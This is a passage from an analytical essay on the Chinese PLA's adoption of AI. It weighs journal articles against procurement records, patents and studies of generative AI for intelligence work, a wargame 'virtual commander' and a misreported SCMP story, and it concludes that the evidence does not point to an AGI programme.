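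Yet he tried several combinations of search terms and found no article that connected the purges with falsified data and falsified data with military AI. The articles that mentioned both AI and falsification were about fraud in civilian statistics, enemy manipulation or technical faults in data sets.

Lim offers two interpretations. The weaker is that military professionals may understand the problem but cannot publish it, because that would mean blaming Xi's campaign for corrupting the PLA's data. The stronger is that the institution has not recognised the connection. He says that public sources cannot settle which is true and that his argument does not need the stronger one.

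The weaker interpretation is more plausible. The CMC's disciplinary rules, issued at the end of 2025, warned against "fabricated training results", so its members know that officers falsify reports. The PLA Daily has explained at length that bad data produces bad AI, and an intelligent officer could easily infer that falsified reports would do the same. The published slogans about incompetent officers came from the CMC's chairmen, but this criticism would be aimed at the chairman.

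The count alone, however, is weaker evidence of censorship than it seems. At about 60 articles a year, false reporting would have come up in roughly 510 articles over the study's eight and a half years. If those articles and the 340 about AI data were spread randomly among the 57,000 that Lim examined, only about three would cover both subjects (340 × 510 / 57,000). The subjects are related, so the overlap should be larger, but few of those articles would mention the purges even if editors allowed it. The political danger of making the connection is a better reason to suspect censorship than the number of articles.

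Lim argues that the weaker interpretation still has serious consequences, because an army cannot use its press to debate a problem or spread a remedy if nobody may name the problem. He goes too far when he concludes that the army cannot address such a problem. Blasko writes that PLA units review each major exercise and send the results up to the CMC in a partly classified process. Inspectors can also punish a commander for inventing training results even if nobody asks in print why he did it.

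These measures would probably work better against individual fraud than against fear. The inspectors who check the data belong to the same disciplinary system that officers fear, so stricter inspections might persuade some officers to be honest and others to hide their failures more carefully. Lim expects the damage to be worst in software that uses human reports to advise commanders, and much smaller in software that tracks submarines or recognises targets from sensor data.

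## Whether purchases and experiments match what is printed

Researchers compare essays on AGI in the military press with purchase requests, contract awards, patents and laboratory papers, because the PLA can print an essay for almost nothing. To buy software, it has to spend money and describe what it wants clearly enough for a company to build it.

All of these records have gaps. A request shows that a PLA unit wanted something, and an award notice shows that a supplier agreed to provide it, but neither shows whether the product worked or whether soldiers used it. Inventors can patent designs they never build. Laboratory papers may describe tests much easier than war, or no tests at all. Nouwens concludes that outsiders lack the reliable information they would need to measure accurately how far the PLA has integrated AI. Public records also leave out secret purchases, which is a serious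 problem for anyone looking for an AGI project.

### What the PLA asked for in 2023 and 2024

CSET's *Harnessed Lightning*, an early count, found 343 contracts for AI-related equipment among more than 66,000 procurement records from 2020. AI was then a small part of what the PLA and state-owned defence companies bought.

*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) covers 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. It counts data collection, virtual reality and smart manufacturing as AI-related, so its total is not directly comparable with the one for 2020. The 2,090 notices that state a value add up to $535.5 million, or about $256,000 each, while China's armed forces spend several hundred billion dollars a year.

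The PLA published 1,249 of these notices between May and December 2024, up about 20 percent from 1,039 in the same months of 2023, although the study gives the rise as 16 percent. State-owned companies won the largest contracts, averaging about $747,000. Companies that reported no state ownership won smaller ones, averaging about $170,000, but they made up 243 of the 338 organisations that won at least two contracts.

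Award notices often give few details about the product, so Probasco and colleagues also examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests from the same two years. They used keywords and an OpenAI language model to find the requests, had the model translate them, and then read a large subset, checking the Chinese text. Some of the documents only announce an intention to buy, so one project could appear more than once, and the counts therefore do not show that about a third of the requests led to contracts.

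Many of the requests were for software to find or track things, such as submarines from sonar data, ships from several sensors combined, and satellites in orbit. One unit asked for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Other units wanted to predict social unrest from news and social media, or to build a library of faked images and video. Budgets were mostly small, many deadlines were only three to six months away, and none of the requests was for a major weapon system.

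These purchases closely match the journal articles about faster kill chains. Most of the targeting requests were for finding, identifying and tracking targets, a few were for assessing damage, and almost none were for choosing a weapon or carrying out the attack. However, the study largely left robots and autonomous vehicles, the machines most likely to fire by themselves, for later reports.

Some requests had little to do with fighting an enemy. One was for a tool to search WeChat and Alipay payment records for signs of gambling, and another was for software to screen thousands of people's online activity. The targets may have been the PLA's own personnel, though the documents do not make this clear.

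The study has two other weaknesses. It does not count requests by purpose, because many were too vague, so its statements about priorities depend on the researchers' judgement. It also omits references to individual documents, which are no longer online, so anyone else would have to ask them for the sources.

### Whether AI is meant to make up for weak officers

*China's AI Arsenal* (Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul, Foreign Affairs, 2026) draws on thousands of requests from three years. It states that China's leaders do not trust the PLA's chain of command, and that the PLA "may be tempted" to use decision-support software as an alternative to its weak and inexperienced officers. In a separate work, Probasco and colleagues state in the summary that the PLA sees such software as a way to compensate for its officers' weaknesses, but later write only that the PLA "may be particularly interested"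 in this use.

The requests are good evidence that the PLA wants these systems but much weaker evidence of why. None of the requests quoted in the study mentions incompetent officers. The United States and Ukraine have also bought or built decision aids, and even an army with excellent officers would want help with more data than people can read. Making up for incompetent officers is a plausible motive mainly because of the "five incapables" and similar complaints, which researchers know about from the military press. The purchases do not independently confirm it.

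Lim sees a contradiction between what the PLA buys and the insistence in its own newspaper, the PLA Daily, that machines cannot replace commanders. Whether there is one depends on what "make up for" means. A weak officer might use the software as a second opinion and remain free to ignore it, which would fit the newspaper's position. Or his superiors might expect him to follow its advice unless he could justify a different choice in writing. That would still be consistent with the newspaper's wording, since he would sign the order, but it would leave him little to decide.

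A purchase request would look the same in both cases. To tell them apart, an analyst would need the PLA's training rules, or records of what happened to officers who rejected the software's advice.

It also matters which commander the newspaper means, because decision aids can centralise command, as Probasco and colleagues point out. If a brigade commander and a general at theatre headquarters see the same map and the same recommended plan, the general can overrule the brigade commander within minutes. A human commander still has the final say, but the brigade commander has lost much of his freedom to the general. Leaders who distrust their junior officers might prefer this to giving authority to a machine.

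The newspaper and the purchases can therefore be consistent, because they concern different layers of command. PLA Daily articles are mostly about who decides and who bears responsibility, while the requests are mostly about who gathers and analyses the information. The two would clearly conflict if the PLA ordered software that could approve an attack or overrule an officer, but none of the requests quoted in the CSET study is for such software. *China's AI Arsenal* mentions prototypes that can identify and strike targets, and drone swarms that coordinate attacks, but does not explain whether a person must approve each strike.

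Lim also links the PLA's turn to AI with the purges. The requests in the CSET study date from 2023 and 2024, so they cannot be a response to the investigations of Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, which the defence ministry announced in January 2026. They could still reflect an older distrust of officers.

### Generative AI in military intelligence

In its June 2025 study of the use of generative AI for intelligence work, Recorded Future compared PLA newspaper articles, academic papers, patent applications, procurement records and contractors' publicity. It did not test the contractors' technical claims, and it warned that companies selling these tools have a reason to exaggerate.

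Chinese documents often use the term "large model" (大模型), which can include systems that do not generate text or images. The analysts counted a reference as generative AI only when other information confirmed it. They found hundreds of likely references to generative AI in procurement records, but only three likely cases of buying or seeking it for intelligence:

- an April 2025 request for a service to collect internet data, answer questions and write reports
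- a November 2024 tender for a system to detect early signs of infectious disease online
- an August 2024 tender for tools to prepare scientific and technical documents for a language model.

Another fifteen projects were plausible but too poorly described to confirm, so a looser standard would have raised the total to eighteen. Even the three cases are weaker evidence about the PLA than they seem, because a state shipbuilding company's research institute issued the August tender, and the April request may also have come from the defence industry. Probasco and colleagues quote nearly identical wording from a request about infectious disease, so the two studies probably describe the same tender.

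The patents describe more ambitious systems. A research academy of the arms maker NORINCO designed a model that would learn from five kinds of intelligence, including intercepted signals and reports from human sources, and help at every stage from planning to evaluation. An institute of the Academy of Military Science proposed a model to turn English websites into Chinese news briefs. NUDT applied for a patent on using language models to process satellite images.

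All three designs adapt existing models, such as Meta's Llama or the Chinese model ChatGLM. Patents can also be unclear about what the inventors used. NUDT's diagrams include OpenAI's logo, but Recorded Future could not tell whether the university had used any OpenAI product.

In this field, the purchases and patents closely match what the press has printed. A PLA Daily article in August 2024 argued that large models could write intelligence briefs but could not replace up-to-date intelligence. In 2023, researchers at the Academy of Military Science had advised the military to introduce generative AI gradually and evaluate the results. The small tenders for report-writing tools fit that advice.

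Hu Xiaofeng's writing shows that practical and speculative ideas can coexist. In March 2023 he wrote in the PLA Daily that ChatGPT could do basic work such as analysing data and supporting decisions. Less than two years later, he and Rong Ming asked in *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* whether people could control AGI at all. If the PLA had bought a chatbot for Hu's office, the purchase would have matched the first article without casting doubt on the second.

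The strongest sign of rapid adoption is how often DeepSeek appears in military and defence-industry procurement records. By late May 2025, Recorded Future had found more than 150 references to the company, though some came from the same documents. The records do not show whether the PLA used the models for intelligence, so the conclusion that it did depends on a claim by TRS, a software contractor that names the National Defense University and the National University of Defense Technology among its customers.

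### A commander confined to wargames

Chen's 2024 article *Chinese scientists create and cage world's first AI commander* describes one of the experiments that sound closest to AGI. Engineers at the NDU's Joint Operations College in Shijiazhuang had created a "virtual commander" with supreme authority over all the services in large computer wargames, and confined it to the laboratory. Chen wrote that it copied a human commander's experience, ways of thinking and flaws. According to EurAsian Times' *China Unveils World's 1st Virtual Military Commander*, it could stand in when too few real commanders were available.

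The engineers' own summary is more modest. Jia, Ming and Ge (2025), in *Virtual commander’s operational decision-making model based on thinking simulation*, wanted to test plans for joint campaigns without people having to play the commanders. Existing simulations lacked a program that could make those decisions. They proposed a framework with separate models of how a commander thinks and behaves, but their abstract reports no battles and no comparison with human officers. (Chen dates the paper to May 2024 and a library catalogue to February 2025, so it probably appeared online before the printed issue.)

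The abstract uses the phrase "man-not-in-loop" to mean only that no human plays in the simulation. A reader who found the phrase in a keyword search could be alarmed, mistaking it for a reference to weapons that fire without approval.

Copying a commander's flaws makes sense in a wargame, though it would be a strange way to pursue AGI. If a plan works only when a machine far better than any PLA general directs it, the PLA learns little about how real generals would fare. The program also has to handle only the simulation's units, maps and rules, which is much less than an AGI would have to handle.

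Rong and Hu belong to the same college, and Hu, as a wargame designer, probably knew of the project. But their essay does not mention it, and no source shows that they worked on it. The connection makes it more credible that Hu had thought about machines as commanders, but it does not make the virtual commander an AGI experiment.

Press reports on such papers also need checking. In January 2024 the South China Morning Post reported, in *China’s military lab AI connects to commercial large language models*, that a PLA laboratory had linked its military AI to commercial chatbots in a process "completely free of human involvement". Shares in Baidu, which made one of the chatbots, fell 11.5 percent in Hong Kong on the next trading day.

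Pekingnology's *Debunking the SCMP report that shaved 36 bln HKD off Baidu* checked the Chinese paper and found only a proposed design for a military AI. The researchers' experiments consisted of typing three questions into two chatbots and recording the answers. Two of the questions concerned an American attack on Libya. The South China Morning Post dated the attack to 2011, but the aircraft and ships in the prompt match the 1986 raid.

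The translated passages support Pekingnology's account. The paper calls its design a preliminary idea and says such systems acquire knowledge less flexibly than people. It also names 通用性 ("generality") as a goal for further research. The word shares its first two characters with the Chinese term for AGI, but the paper's example of generality is a system that can handle military units at different levels of detail.

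### What evidence would point to an AGI programme

An army that wants AGI and one that wants useful chatbots might buy some of the same chips and hire some of the same engineers. Their records should differ in other ways:

| Evidence | Adoption of general-purpose models | A programme aimed at AGI | What the studies report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Installing or adapting existing ones | Training new ones meant to surpass them | Requests for DeepSeek; patents based on existing models |
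| Computing power | Enough to run models for users | Very large clusters for training | Requests for Nvidia and AMD chips, with no quantities |
| Schedule | Months | Years of sustained funding | Often three to six months |
| Tests | Accuracy on known tasks | Success at many unfamiliar kinds of work | Targets such as 97 percent accuracy in recognising a face from the side |
| Control | Checking answers for errors | Supervising a system more capable than its users | Concern about errors and reliability |

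Nothing in these studies points to an AGI programme. *China's AI Arsenal* concludes that China is "not waiting for AI breakthroughs" and is experimenting with what is already available. Published contract values are consistent with this, as two years' worth add up to less than the cost of one of the largest AI data centres.

Evidence about computing power would be the most useful, because training a leading model takes far more computing power than running one. The available studies are weakest here. Probasco and colleagues left most requests for semiconductors to a later report, so readers cannot tell whether the PLA wanted a few servers or thousands of chips. The records in these studies also end before Xi called in July 2026 for an "intelligent military system", so they cannot show what the PLA bought afterwards.

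The PLA may not need its own AGI programme. The translator of *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* quotes DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as saying that his company's goal is AGI. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and by February its name was appearing in military and defence-industry procurement documents. If a Chinese company built an AGI, the PLA could try to obtain it just as quickly, and its interest might not appear in purchase records until the system existed.
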